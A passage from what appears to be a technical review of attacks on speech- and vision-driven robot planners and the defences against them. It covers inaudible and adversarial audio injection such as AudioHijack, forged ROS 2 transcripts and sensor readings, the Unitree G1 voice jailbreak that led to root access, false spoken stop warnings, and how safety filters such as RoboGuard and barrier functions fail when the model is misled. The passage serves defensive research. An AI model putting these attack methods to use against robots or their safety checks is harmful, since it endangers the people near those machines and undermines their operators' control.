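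The paper describes the physical results as strongly aligned with the simulation, which is roughly true of the microphone attacks but not of several camera attacks. For example, the projected image hardly affected the three newer policies in the simulator, but on the real arm they completed the task in only two of 30 trials combined. Either the simulated attacks were too mild or the policies were more fragile on the real arm, where they had learned the task from only an hour of recorded movements. Some failures were dangerous in themselves, with arms dropping objects or hitting their surroundings.

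Adversarial training, which adds attacked examples to the training data, improved results in the simulator. At medium strength, average success under the six camera attacks rose from 28% to 51% for OpenVLA and from 87% to 96% for OpenVLA-OFT. π0 and π0-fast had less room to improve and gained about two percentage points each. Performance on clean images fell by at most about three points. However, the policies were tested on the same six kinds of attack they were trained on. The training included neither microphone attack, so these results give no reason to expect resistance to a false spoken command.

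### When the model hears sound directly

Some models take in audio directly instead of a transcript. This lets them use tone of voice and background noise, but it also gives an attacker more to manipulate, because a change in the sound can affect the model even if it doesn't form any words.

Ling and colleagues played their inaudible prompts to two models that process sound directly. GLM-4-Voice answered instead of refusing in 98% of trials, and Qwen-Omni-Turbo did so in 58%. Grok-4's rate of 78% falls between them, so processing sound directly doesn't clearly make a model easier or harder to jailbreak with hidden speech. These prompts still consisted of words, which a transcript would have revealed.

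*Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* introduced AudioHijack, an attack that doesn't need words. It starts with a harmless recording x, such as music, and looks for an altered version x′ that satisfies

Behaviour( M(x′, c) ) = B, with Similarity(x′, x) > τ

M is the model, c is whatever the user says or types, B is the behaviour the attacker wants, and τ is the least similarity the attacker will accept. The attacker controls the recording but doesn't know c in advance, so the attack prepares the recording against many possible user requests and pushes the model to pay more attention to the recording than to the user. The changes to the recording resemble the natural echo of a room.

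Across 13 models, the recordings' average success rate with new user requests was between 79% and 96%, depending on the kind of misbehaviour. On one model, Voxtral-Mini, recordings prepared for many requests succeeded in more than 77% of trials with new ones, compared with 18% to 65% for recordings prepared for a single request.

The researchers also made models misuse software tools, for instance by downloading a file or sending an email. Some planners move a robot by calling a tool, so an attacker who can make a model call an email tool could plausibly make a planner call a "cross the road" tool.

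AudioHijack needs much more access than shouting does, because the attacker must have the weights of the target model or a related one. Recordings made using public copies of two models caused tool misuse in 58% and 65% of trials on the commercial versions. The rate fell to 41% when the commercial model shared the audio encoder but not the language backbone. The attack also worked better with recordings of at least ten seconds, which is much longer than a spoken command such as "go" that takes less than a second.

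Simple defences mostly failed. Asking the model whether its answer fitted the user's request caught 28% of attacks. Warning the model in advance reduced the attack success rate by less than seven percentage points for most kinds of misbehaviour. Distorting the audio and comparing the model's responses was little better than guessing at detecting attacks.

A detector that examined the model's attention did much better, catching 93% of attacks, and 98% of its alarms were correct. It caught only 69% when the attacker adapted to it. Even without such adaptation, false alarms could be a problem in daily use. If the test contained equal numbers of normal and attacked recordings, about 2% of the normal ones set off an alarm. At that rate, a robot that heard one attack in every 1,000 recordings would raise about 20 false alarms for each correct one.

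Neither study tested a robot. Ling and colleagues measured what chat models wrote, and the commercial tests of AudioHijack submitted recordings through the providers' APIs. Speech-π0.5, the robot policy described earlier, takes in speech without a transcript, so it would be a natural target for a direct test. A hidden spoken command clear enough for it to recognize would probably have the same effect as a typed one. It is still unknown whether wordless perturbations could steer its movements.

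### False text inserted after transcription

An attacker who can send messages to the robot's programs can inject a command without playing any audio. The robot in *RIPA* runs on ROS 2, a common framework for passing messages between a robot's programs. By default, ROS 2 doesn't check who sent a message, so another program on the same network could publish a false transcript. The audio experiment was close to this attack in practice, because every run sent the robot saved text.

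Comparing the transcript with the original recording would expose changes to the transcript, unless the attacker had also altered the recording. Authenticating messages would keep outsiders from publishing false ones, but it would not help if the attacker controlled the transcription service, because the false text would then come from an approved sender.

*RIPA* tested this kind of access on a different input, the laser range sensor that measures the distance to nearby objects. Software divided the robot's surroundings into eight sectors, described each one in words such as "clear" or "close", and put the descriptions into the language model's standing instructions. The attacker published false distance readings, which the software then turned into text.

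All 90 attack runs succeeded. A false obstacle in front made the robot turn, and false obstacles on all sides made it stop. It also stopped when the way ahead was clear but the other seven sectors appeared blocked.

The result is weak evidence about the model's judgement because the model, as described, had no camera image to compare with the readings, so turning or stopping was reasonable. False readings are harder to detect afterwards than forged motor commands, because the robot's log records a sensible reaction to an obstacle. All three attacks made the robot more cautious, much as a false spoken warning might. The stop-sign attacker instead needs a report that a dangerous path is clear, which the study didn't test.

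### The takeover of a Unitree humanoid

In late 2025, security researchers showed that a spoken sentence could compromise a commercial robot. OODA Loop's *Single voice command exposes humanoid robots to hijacking and cascading attacks* reported that attackers took over robots by voice or wireless link and spread the attack to other machines in demonstrations at GEEKCon, a hacking contest in Shanghai. The contest's awards list (GEEKCON, 2025) credits Shipei Qu and Zikai Xu of the security company Darknavy with exploiting "multiple unknown vulnerabilities". Darknavy also organises the contest, so the award is not an independent assessment.

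Qu, Xu and Xiao gave their own account, *Skynet Starter Kit*, at a conference in Hamburg that December. They explain that a single spoken or typed sentence jailbroke the language-model agent on a humanoid robot made by the Chinese company Unitree. From there they gained root access, or complete control of the robot's operating system. heise's *39C3* identifies the robot as the G1, which uses ChatGPT to turn voice commands into actions, and reports that the injected sentences made the agent run system commands.

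The language model failed by accepting the hostile sentence. The software then ran the model's output as system commands with full privileges, an ordinary software flaw that let the attacker take over the system. If the software had allowed the model to choose only from a short list of movements, the sentence could at most have triggered one of them.

Several of the team's other attacks did not involve a language model. heise reports that the G1's radio link had no encryption and only weak authentication, so an attacker could steer the robot without having touched it. Unitree replied that it could fix this only in its next generation of hardware. Qu and colleagues also exploited a flaw in the company's cloud service to reach any G1 connected to the internet.

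The violent demonstrations are easy to mistake for jailbreaks. In one, a robot punched a test dummy when it heard a codeword, but only after the researchers had modified its control software. *Robots Can Be Hacked in Minutes, Chinese Cybersecurity Experts Warn* (Qiao, 2025), a report for the news service Yicai, describes another in which a Unitree humanoid rushed at the reporter, swinging its fist. A Darknavy researcher described that attack as a remote takeover followed by direct control of the motors.

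An attack can also spread between robots without speech. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) describes a Bluetooth flaw that could let an infected Unitree robot infect others nearby. In August 2026, The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) reported two more ways to gain root access, one of which starts over Bluetooth.

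Conversation alone may be enough for some physical attacks. Antipov (2026), in *Взлом? Не, просто поговорили — и робопес Unitree напал на человека* ("A hack? No, they just talked, and a Unitree robot dog attacked a person"), reported on a demonstration at the Black Hat security conference that August. The demonstration is closer to the false spoken "go" than Darknavy's attack is, because the words themselves led to the action. Darknavy's researchers had root access, so they could have driven a robot past a stop sign whatever its model saw or heard.

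## When injected speech contradicts what the camera shows

A model receives a false spoken command along with the camera image, so it has enough information to detect a contradiction, such as a voice reporting a spill on a dry floor or saying "go" in front of a stop sign. Researchers have studied such contradictions mostly with false warnings, which make a robot stop, and much less with speech that tells it to proceed.

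*Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-Controlled Robots* (Steinberg and Gal, 2026) is the most detailed study of false warnings. An ordinary denial-of-service attack makes a computer system unavailable, often by overloading it. In the semantic version, the attacker injects a short, plausible warning, and the robot stops because its model treats the warning as real. This isn't a jailbreak, because the robot is following its safety rules when it stops.

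### Fifteen phrases and four planners

Steinberg and Gal simulated a household robot controlled by one of four vision-language planners: Gemini-3-Flash, GPT-5-Nano, InternVL3.5-38B or Qwen3-VL-32B. At each decision, the planner received a computer-generated image of a room, the conversation so far, a task such as fetching a baby's bottle, and the false warning. It then chose an action from a list that included "stop", "alert human" and "acknowledge". They used no audio or physical robot, so they tested how planners respond to a transcript.

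Eight of the 15 phrases were orders to stop, five in English and three in Chinese, and the other seven described hazards. An attack succeeded if the planner chose to stop. A full sentence ordering the robot to stop immediately worked in 33.9% of trials, and the single word "stop" worked in 10.4%. These figures are averages over all planners, prompts and ways of routing the audio. They include prompts designed to resist the attack, so an unprotected planner would stop more often.

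### Claims the camera can check

The hazard reports worked less often than most of the orders. The table gives the percentage of trials in which each report stopped the robot, and the percentage in which it caused any disruption, including cases where the robot sent a human a false alert or gave an acknowledgement instead of doing the task. The last two columns cover only the setup in which speech from the operator and everyone else appears in one audio transcript.

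| Reported hazard | Stopped, all arrangements | Stopped, shared transcript | Any disruption, shared transcript |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overheating motor | 10.9 | 15.7 | 52.1 |
| Smoke | 4.1 | 5.8 | 48.6 |
| Gas leak | 3.8 | 5.0 | 59.0 |
| Human hand | 3.2 | 4.0 | 24.2 |
| Spill | 2.4 | 3.2 | 23.6 |
| Child | 2.0 | 2.6 | 27.7 |
| Structural crack | 1.7 | 1.5 | 38.6 |

Steinberg and Gal explain the pattern by whether the camera image can contradict the report. A picture of a dry floor contradicts a report of a spill, but a picture of the room doesn't show the temperature inside a motor. The gas leak report doesn't fit this explanation, because gas doesn't show up on camera either, yet the report stopped the robot in only 3.8% of trials.

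The wording may explain the difference. An overheating motor is a fault in the robot itself, so stopping is the obvious response, while a gas leak is a reason to warn the people in the house. The disruption figures support this reading, since the gas leak phrase caused more disruption than any other in the study, including the orders to stop.

Those figures are also stronger evidence for visual checking than the stop rates. The two hazards a camera can't see disrupted the robot about twice as often as the spill, the hand or the child. Smoke and a crack, which could easily be out of view, had rates in between.

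The evidence is still indirect. The study used only one phrase for each hazard, and the wording of several phrases varies between tables. For example, the spill is "liquid" in one table and "chemical" in another. The study doesn't report a direct test, which would keep the phrase fixed and change only the picture, for example by adding a real spill.

Wording clearly matters for the orders, which make no claim about the scene. A Chinese order meaning "stop now" stopped Qwen in 68.6% of trials and GPT-5-Nano in 13.7%. Steinberg and Gal conclude that planners respond most to their developers' main language, but InternVL, from a Chinese laboratory, responded most to an English order.

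The stop-sign robot could check the claim "the road is clear" against its camera image. But "go" is an order with no factual claim to check, so the planner can reject it only by applying the rule that a stop sign takes priority over the order.

### How the robot receives the warning

The study compared three ways of sending input to the planner. In the first, the operator and everyone else shared one transcript. In the second, software marked the operator's words as verified and other speech as unknown. In the third, the operator typed. The table gives attack success rates in percent across all 15 phrases and seven prompts.

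| Planner | Shared transcript | Speakers marked | Operator types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 8.1 | 10.4 | 3.9 |
| GPT-5-Nano | 6.7 | 6.5 | 2.2 |
| InternVL3.5 | 11.8 | 4.9 | 3.7 |
| Qwen3-VL | 12.2 | 14.0 | 3.0 |

Marking the attacker as unknown helped only InternVL. The other three planners stopped about as often as before or slightly more often, even though they had the information they needed to distrust the warning. Including provenance in a planner's input is therefore not enough to protect a robot.

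The lower rates in the last column are harder to interpret because the paper describes this arrangement in two ways, which lead to different advice for developers. According to the setup, the operator types while the false warning still arrives as audio, so the lower rates would show the benefit of giving the operator a separate channel. But the discussion treats the warning as part of the typed text, and concludes that labelling words as audio gives them extra authority.

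### Several warnings at once

Steinberg and Gal also injected two or three warnings together, either repeating one phrase or using different ones. The table gives attack success rates in percent for six of the stronger phrases.

| Planner | One warning | Two, repeated | Two, different | Three, repeated | Three, different |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 74.2 | 75.0 | 77.5 | 80.0 | 98.3 |
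| InternVL3.5 | 38.3 | 35.8 | 65.8 | 29.2 | 79.2 |
| Qwen3-VL | 70.0 | 45.8 | 90.0 | 43.3 | 90.0 |
| GPT-5-Nano | 64.6 | 69.4 | 96.7 | 59.4 | 95.6 |

Different phrases were more effective than a repeated phrase for every planner, though the advantage for pairs on Gemini was only 2.5 percentage points. Pairs of different phrases were 1.0 to 2.0 times as effective as repeated pairs, and triples of different phrases were 1.2 to 2.7 times as effective as repeated triples. These results don't support the paper's claim that two different phrases are 2 to 4 times as effective as a repeated one, or the range of 2 to 8 times it gives elsewhere.

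Steinberg and Gal suggest that planners treat different warnings as independent evidence of one emergency. A simpler explanation is that two phrases give the attacker two chances to use one that works. If the phrases succeed independently with probabilities p and q, then

P(at least one works) = 1 − (1 − p)(1 − q)

Using each planner's rate for one warning as both p and q gives 93% for Gemini, 62% for InternVL, 91% for Qwen and 87% for GPT-5-Nano. The average is 83%, close to the observed average of 82.5% for different pairs. These results alone don't show that the planners combine evidence.

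A separate comparison favours the paper's explanation. On their own, stop orders succeeded 19.5% of the time and hazard reports 5.2%. By the same formula, combining two different stop orders should succeed about 35% of the time, but the observed rate was 28.0%. Combining a hazard report with a stop order should succeed about 24% of the time, but the observed rate was 31.3%. The calculation is rough because the averages may cover different conditions.

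The planners' written reasons also often cited both warnings. But the required output format put the action before the reasons, so a planner could have chosen to stop and justified it afterward.

### Telling the planner to distrust what it hears

The researchers then added rules to the planner's standing instructions. They count seven defences, but one is a baseline that treats audio as normal input. The table gives average percentages across the four planners for the five strongest phrases.

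| Rule for the planner | Forced stops | Any disruption |
|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 67.6 | 72.1 |
| Act only on the registered operator's voice | 57.8 | 69.5 |
| Check the warning against the camera | 30.6 | 49.7 |
| Continue cautiously and ask the operator | 24.2 | 53.0 |
| Reason through four checks before stopping | 22.0 | 42.3 |
| Do not act on audio | 11.7 | 40.9 |
| Wait for three consistent signals within five seconds | 9.1 | 40.9 |

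The voice rule did little, which isn't surprising because a planner can't recognise a voice from text. Waiting for three signals gave the lowest rate of forced stops, but an attacker could repeat the warning, and a person who shouted a real warning once would have to shout again.

Checking speech against the camera had opposite effects on different planners. It cut forced stops from 71% to 13% for Gemini and from 70% to 10% for GPT-5-Nano, but raised them from 45% to 71% for InternVL. The paper doesn't explain the increase. The most effective phrases were mostly orders to stop, which give the planner no visible hazard to look for, so the check may work better against speech that reports a hazard.

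A planner that follows a rule not to act on audio will ignore real warnings, such as a person shouting that the robot is about to hit someone. With this rule, every planner's response to genuine hazards was below 7%, and GPT-5-Nano's was 0.6%. The paper doesn't make clear how these responses were measured or how high they were without the rule, so it is uncertain how much the rule lowered them.

Steinberg and Gal conclude that defences change the form of disruption but don't remove it, which describes Qwen best. When told not to act on audio, Qwen stopped in only 10% of attacks, but in another 88% it acknowledged the warning instead of continuing its task. But the attack's reported net effect was 31.5 percentage points, which implies that Qwen failed to advance its task in about two thirds of trials even without a false warning. The same rule cut Gemini's total disruption from 77% to 5%.

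The rule worked less well over longer conversations. In four-turn tests, it reduced Gemini's forced stops from 63.0% to zero, but the attack still disrupted 30.7% of the turns in which it occurred. Disruption remained above 70% for InternVL and Qwen.

### From stopping a robot to making it go

A false warning makes a robot too cautious, while the stop-sign attacker wants it to be less cautious, so the success rates for one attack don't carry over to the other. A planner that stops without a good reason usually just wastes time, so a sensible developer might let anyone stop the robot but only the operator restart it. *Voice Agents* (2026) explains that a stop command may have to interrupt a movement in progress, and that recognising a speaker doesn't determine which commands that person may give. Hinojosa and colleagues found a similar asymmetry in their sticker experiment, where "DANGER"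 changed the models' decisions far more than "SAFE" did.

One of Steinberg and Gal's results suggests the two attacks may still share a cause. They tested a copy of Qwen whose makers had removed the internal patterns associated with safety training. The attack success rate barely changed, rising from 13.8% to 14.5%. If Qwen stops because it generally follows instructions, not because of its safety training, the same tendency could make it obey a "go". The result covers only one model, and the removal method comes from research on refusing harmful requests. Responding to warnings may depend on different patterns.

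In *AuthGuard-R*, Chepuri and Srivastava (2026) tested whether false orders could redirect a robot. They gave two planners, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen2.5 7B, an authorised task along with a conflicting instruction presented as a sign, a printed note or an audio transcript. The planners followed the false instruction in 109 of 240 trials. The researchers chose physically safe changes, such as delivery to a different room, so that the planners didn't have to ignore a visible danger to obey.

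### Unsafe instructions to driving models

*SafeDriveVLA* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a case closer to the false "go", using typed instructions and end-to-end policies in a driving simulator. As a dangerous event began, the policy received an instruction that would have been safe in another scene but was unsafe in that one. On 150 such routes, the best version of an earlier model, SimLingo, had 60 collisions, while the paper's new model had 38. The new model predicts what would happen if it followed the instruction strictly, then selects one of three modes (follow, follow cautiously or override) before it outputs any movement.

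Some of the 38 collisions might have happened without the instruction, since SafeDriveVLA succeeds on only 68.64% of routes in the ordinary version of the benchmark. Xie and colleagues point out that a model that ignores every instruction looks safe in a conflict test, so they separately tested whether models follow instructions on empty roads with green lights. SimLingo completed none of the lane changes it was told to make there.

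Driving models often follow instructions poorly. *Language2Drive* (You, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested policies with two different but feasible instructions in the same scene, such as turning left and going straight. In 93.2% of successful simulator runs, the policy failed when given the other instruction. The benchmark also includes six cases in which obeying the request literally would be unsafe or impossible, but that is too few to show how often a model would obey.

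Tests of spoken driving commands usually don't include a camera image that contradicts the command. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026) used live speech, which Whisper transcribed for four language models, including GPT 5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. It scored the models' choices against a keyword rule and did not assess whether the commands were safe in the scene. *From Intent to Action* (2026) presents 202 scenarios with in-car voice commands, in which a model can obey, refuse, ask for confirmation, or return control to the driver.

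The command module in *Jev with Foresight* (2026) blocked all 23 unsafe requests in a set of 138 commands and none of the safe ones. But a request to run a red light is recognizably unsafe from the words alone, whereas the safety of a bare "go" depends on what the camera shows.

### Models that take in sound and images together

*A Systematic Study of Cross-Modal Typographic Attacks on Audio-Visual Reasoning* (Chen and Ghadiyaram, 2026) tested models that hear speech directly. In its robot experiment, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B received two camera images and a spoken instruction, then picked one of ten tasks. Without an attack, it chose correctly in 180 of 200 trials. When the researchers added speech naming a different task, it chose that task in 50 trials. When they also put matching text on one of the images, it did so in 140. A harmless sentence added in the same ways had no effect.

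This is the closest equivalent to combining an altered sign with a spoken "go", but all ten tasks were harmless and no robot moved. The researchers also didn't test the written text alone, so the increase from 50 to 140 could come mostly from that text.

They did separate the two in questions about what a video shows. The table gives the percentage of answers that matched the attacker's choice. The last two columns come from WorldSense, a harder multiple-choice test that requires both sound and images.

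| Model | Visual questions, speech | Visual questions, text in video | Visual questions, both | WorldSense, no attack | WorldSense, speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 24.3 | 50.3 | 83.1 | 17.7 | 60.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 2.4 | 5.8 | 9.3 | 14.6 | 48.3 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.8 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 9.5 | 43.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.2 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 10.0 | 32.2 |

Matching speech and text seem to reinforce each other for Qwen, since independent effects would give a combined rate of only about 62%. The Gemini models almost always answered from the picture when asked to name a visible object, but were much easier to mislead on WorldSense, where the added speech stated one of the possible answers. A strong model might therefore recognise a stop sign reliably and still accept a false spoken statement about a more complicated junction.

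Chen and Ghadiyaram also tested speech that described harmful material as safe. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B labelled 26.2% of a set of harmful videos as harmful without the speech and only 8.0% with it. The speech also made the model less likely to label harmless videos as harmful, so it shifted the answers in general rather than hiding the harm. The speech contradicted what the harmful videos showed, but the model judged these videos poorly even without it.

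Instructions and training gave little protection. On WorldSense, a reminder to ignore instructions embedded in the video reduced the attack success rate from 60.6% to 58.8%. Training on videos with misleading speech reduced it to 52.0%.

Other studies disagree about whether sound or vision dominates. *Do Audio-Visual Large Language Models Really See and Hear?* (2026) found that models favour the picture when it conflicts with the sound, even when asked to describe the sound. *AVI-Bench* (2026) found that most models answered better without the conflicting input. The tasks may explain the difference, since injected speech, unlike background noise, can specify what a model should answer.

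The hardest of the 25 question types in *C3PO* (Mukherjee, Negi and colleagues, 2026) paired a video showing the cause of an event with a voice confidently blaming something else. Models did much better on another type of conflict, in which the speech contained an explicit disclaimer and a separate image could settle the matter. That type had both the disclaimer and the image, so the comparison doesn't show which one helped. The best model tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 73.2% of all questions correctly, compared with 88.6% for people.

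None of these audio-visual tests moved a robot. Nan and colleagues did not report how their speech-driven policy responds to a command that contradicts the scene. In *Safety in Embodied AI*, a survey of more than 500 papers, Li and colleagues list the fragility of systems that combine several senses as one of the field's overlooked problems.

Researchers do not appear to have published a test in which a robot hears "go", sees a stop sign or another safety cue, and then either moves or stays still. The quantity to measure would be

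P(crosses | sign, "go") − P(crosses | sign, harmless speech)

The test would also have to show that the robot obeys "go" when there is no sign, to rule out a policy that ignores speech.

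## Defences that do not rely on the model's judgement

A planner that detects a stop sign but also receives a false spoken "go" may still plan to cross, so developers can add checks that don't depend on its decision. These checks can apply to the source of an input, to the plan before the robot carries it out, or to the robot's motion. Many of them still use a second model to identify hazards or write rules, so an attacker can defeat them by misleading that model.

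Researchers have concentrated on defending the last steps before movement. Only two of the 61 defences in the survey by Liu and colleagues cover networks and internal messages.

### Authenticating a voice

Speaker verification software turns a recording into a vector e that describes the voice, then compares it with a vector stored when the operator enrolled. It accepts the speaker if

cos(e, e_operator) ≥ τ

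A low threshold τ admits more impostors, while a high one rejects the operator more often, for instance in traffic noise. Even a low rate of false acceptances can be too high if an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of being wrongly accepted, an impostor has about a 40% chance of getting through at least once in 50 tries.

A recording or synthetic copy of the operator's voice may also pass, because the comparison measures only similarity. A liveness check looks for evidence that a person is speaking live, and might do so by searching for traces of a loudspeaker or asking the speaker to repeat a random phrase. Asking for a random phrase defeats an old recording, but not a voice-cloning program that can produce new sentences quickly. Searching for traces can also fail. In the inaudible-speech experiments described earlier, two of the three recording devices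 filtered out the high frequencies that would have revealed the attack.

Verifying who spoke does not establish whether they were talking to the robot. Wang and colleagues cite SELMA, a speech model that detects, as it processes the sound, whether someone is addressing the device. This could help prevent the robot from moving when its real operator says "go" to a friend. But much of the research on speaker verification concerns voice assistants, and its results may not hold for a moving robot on a noisy street.

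These checks have to happen before or alongside transcription. Suppose the operator and an impostor both say "go", and the speech-to-text software produces the same transcript, T. With the same image o and standing instructions q, the planner then receives identical inputs, so

P(cross | T, o, q, operator spoke) = P(cross | T, o, q, impostor spoke)

No wording of q can make the planner reject the impostor's "go" without also making it reject the operator's. This explains why telling planners to obey only the registered voice did little against false warnings.

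Software can verify the speaker and attach the result to the transcript, but such labels helped only one of the four planners that Steinberg and Gal tested. It is safer for the software to withhold unauthorised commands from the planner.

### Authenticating internal messages

An attacker can bypass a voice check by sending a false transcript directly to the planner. To prevent this, the sending program can use a secret key to compute a short code from each message, and the receiver can verify the code. Including a counter in the message stops an attacker from replaying an old "go" command. ROS 2, the messaging framework, offers security features, but Liu and colleagues report research showing that key storage, configuration and deployment can remain vulnerable even when developers turn these features on.

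A valid authentication code proves only that an approved program sent the message. If an impostor says "go", the speech-to-text program will transcribe the word correctly and authenticate the transcript. The authenticated message therefore has to include the result of the speaker check. Liu and colleagues recommend labelling every input with its source, authority, integrity and age, and with the actions it may influence.

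### Screening instructions against the scene

An authorised user can also give a dangerous order. *Preventing Robotic Jailbreaking via Multimodal Domain Adaptation* (Marchiori, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) introduced J-DAPT, a detector that labels an instruction and its images as safe or unsafe before the planner receives them. It uses CLIP to turn both into vectors and an attention layer to relate them, so it can label the same instruction safe in one scene and unsafe in another.

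Robot jailbreaks are scarce, so the researchers trained the detector on general data, including 28,000 jailbreaks of chat models, and adjusted it to resemble harmless robot data. If z is a vector from the general data, the adjustment is

z′ = C_robot^(1/2) C_general^(−1/2) z

Each matrix C describes how the components of the vectors in one dataset vary together. The adjustment replaces the general data's pattern of variation with the robot data's.

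J-DAPT, a jailbreak detector, averaged 98.85% accuracy in tests on cars, boats and a robot dog, and took about 0.08 seconds per input. Simple detectors trained only on general data were 52% to 73% accurate, where guessing would give 50%. Some large models used as detectors matched J-DAPT's accuracy on the driving test but took 10 seconds or more when given all the video frames.

J-DAPT's 98.85% is its accuracy on equal numbers of safe and unsafe inputs, although Marchiori and colleagues describe it as the share of attacks stopped. They give no separate false-alarm rate. If every error were a false alarm, J-DAPT would reject 2.3% of safe inputs.

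One result also casts doubt on the claim that the detector needs no robot jailbreaks. When the researchers replaced CLIP with another model, BLIP, accuracy on the driving test was 0%. They note that reversing the labels would bring accuracy to 100%, but a developer would need some labelled attacks to know to reverse them.

J-DAPT's results give little indication of whether it would detect either part of the stop-sign attack. Its safe training examples were questions about ordinary pictures and its unsafe ones were jailbreaks, and a bare "go" resembles neither. The study also assumes that the attacker can't alter the scene. Because CLIP can mistake an object for whatever a label on it names, an altered sign might mislead the detector as well as the planner.

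### Turning safety rules into logic

*Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) describes RoboGuard, a system that checks the robot's plan instead of the user's instruction. RoboGuard starts with rules in ordinary language, such as "do not harm others". A separate language model receives these rules, a description of the robot's possible actions, and a world model that lists the places and objects the robot has found. This language model never receives the user's instruction, so a spoken command can't influence its output directly.

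This model converts the rules into linear temporal logic, a formal language for describing the order of events. Its symbols include G for "always", U for "until" and ¬ for "not". A ban on entering region 1 becomes G ¬goto(region_1). A rule for the stop-sign robot could be

¬cross U stop

which means that the robot must not cross until it has stopped. The plan "approach, cross" breaks this rule, while "approach, stop, cross" satisfies it.

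RoboGuard combines the formulas into an automaton, a set of states connected by the robot's actions, and runs the plan through it one action at a time. If the run ends in an accepting state, the robot may proceed. Otherwise, RoboGuard replaces the plan with one that satisfies the formulas. This step requires no judgement, and Ravichandran and colleagues prove that its result always complies with the formulas. RoboGuard fails when the language model omits a formula or writes the wrong one.

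The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that led to unsafe plans in simulation, with GPT-4o as both the planner and the rule-writing model.

| Attack | Without RoboGuard | With RoboGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 1.3 | 0.2 |
| Fixed jailbreak template | 82.3 | 0.9 |
| RoboPAIR | 92.3 | 2.3 |
| RoboPAIR, told RoboGuard's decisions | not tested | 2.5 |
| RoboPAIR, with access to its rules and world model | not tested | 5.2 |

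The RoboGuard paper concludes that the defence keeps unsafe behaviour below 3% even in adversarial settings, but the rate was higher under the strongest attack. On a real wheeled robot, the RoboPAIR attack succeeded on all 35 harmful requests without RoboGuard and on none when RoboGuard was used.

RoboGuard allowed every safe task, but these were mostly easy cases such as inspecting a plant or counting chairs, so the result is little evidence about false alarms when a permitted action comes close to breaking a rule. Each check takes one model query and about 4,300 tokens, but the paper doesn't give the delay in seconds. The rule-writing model also has to reason step by step, since removing that reasoning raised the attack success rate in one set of environments from 4.3% to 12.8%. The check is probably too slow to run between motor commands, but the delay might be acceptable before a robot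 starts to cross a road.

The most informed attacker in these tests could read the world model but not change it. Ravichandran and colleagues acknowledge that RoboGuard needs an accurate world model. In one run, RoboGuard wrote no rule about people until the robot had found a person. Similarly, if the robot records an altered stop sign as permission to go, RoboGuard has no basis for writing "¬cross U stop".

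### Enforcing a stop line

A motion filter checks the commands sent to the motors, so it can also protect an end-to-end policy that writes no plan. Many such filters use a control barrier function, h(x), which is zero or positive when the robot's state x is safe. *Control Barrier Functions* (2019), an overview of the method, includes its use in automotive safety systems. The filter looks for the command u closest to the policy's own:

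min ‖u − u_policy‖², subject to dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

The function α limits how quickly h may fall, and the limit tightens to zero as h approaches zero. If the robot starts in a safe state and the filter can always find a command that meets this limit, the robot stays safe.

Suppose a vehicle is travelling at v = 10 m/s and can brake at b = 5 m/s². It needs v²/(2b) = 10 metres to stop. With a known stop line d = 12 metres ahead, a suitable barrier function is

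h = d − v²/(2b) = 12 − 10 = 2 metres

If the vehicle's acceleration is a, h changes at a rate of −v(1 + a/b). Once h reaches zero, the filter requires a ≤ −5, which is full braking. Before that, the limit on a depends on α. With α(h) = h, the filter requires braking at 4 m/s² when the line is 12 metres away. With α(h) = 5h, it lets the vehicle hold its speed at that distance but not accelerate. In both cases, a policy that speeds up in response to "go" can't drive the vehicle over the line.

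At 10 m/s, the vehicle covers the two spare metres in 0.2 seconds. A check as fast as J-DAPT would use 0.8 metres of them, while a 10-second check would let the vehicle travel 100 metres. The guarantee also depends on how hard the vehicle can brake. If a wet road reduced deceleration to 3 m/s², the vehicle would need 16.7 metres to stop and would overshoot the line by 4.7 metres.

If the altered sign was never recognised as a stop sign, d has no value, so the filter has no line to enforce and passes on the policy's command unchanged.

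### What limits AEGIS

*VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) applies this kind of filter to robot arms. Its system, AEGIS, uses a vision-language model to identify the single most important obstacle from the instruction and the camera image. Other software locates that object and encloses it in an ellipsoid. The filter then keeps a second ellipsoid, around the robot's hand, from touching the first.

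The tests of AEGIS used π0.5 on simulated tabletop tasks with added obstacles. The table gives percentages of episodes when the arm could both move and rotate its hand.

| Task group | No collision, π0.5 | No collision, with AEGIS | Task completed, π0.5 | Task completed, with AEGIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 14.0 | 68.0 | 59.3 | 68.5 |
| Goal | 20.0 | 76.5 | 60.0 | 82.8 |
| Object | 18.0 | 71.3 | 57.5 | 72.5 |
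| Long | 16.5 | 59.8 | 54.3 | 46.3 |
| Average | 17.1 | 68.9 | 57.8 | 67.5 |

When the arm could move but not rotate its hand, AEGIS raised the collision-free rate from 18.7% to 77.9%. Hu and colleagues attribute the remaining collisions mainly to errors in identifying or locating the obstacle, and some to parts of the arm that the filter doesn't cover. Their safety proof assumes the obstacle has been identified and enclosed correctly, so these collisions don't contradict it, but they do show how much even an accurate filter depends on its input.

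The filter adds 0.356 milliseconds per step, about 2% of the control cycle. That figure can't include a call to the vision-language model at every step, because even a whole cycle, about 19 milliseconds, is too short for one. The results don't show how often the filter intervened unnecessarily. Average task completion rose, so false alarms can't have done great harm overall, but completion fell on the long tasks.

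Hu and colleagues tested ordinary obstacles, not deliberate attacks. The vision-language model uses the instruction and the image to choose the obstacle, so an attacker who controls either could lead it to choose the wrong object.

Among newer filters, *VLPSA* (2026) protects the robot's full body, and *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (2026) applies the barrier to a sequence of planned actions instead of only the next one. Neither change would help the filter enforce a stop line that the robot had failed to recognise.

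### Finding the line without the sign

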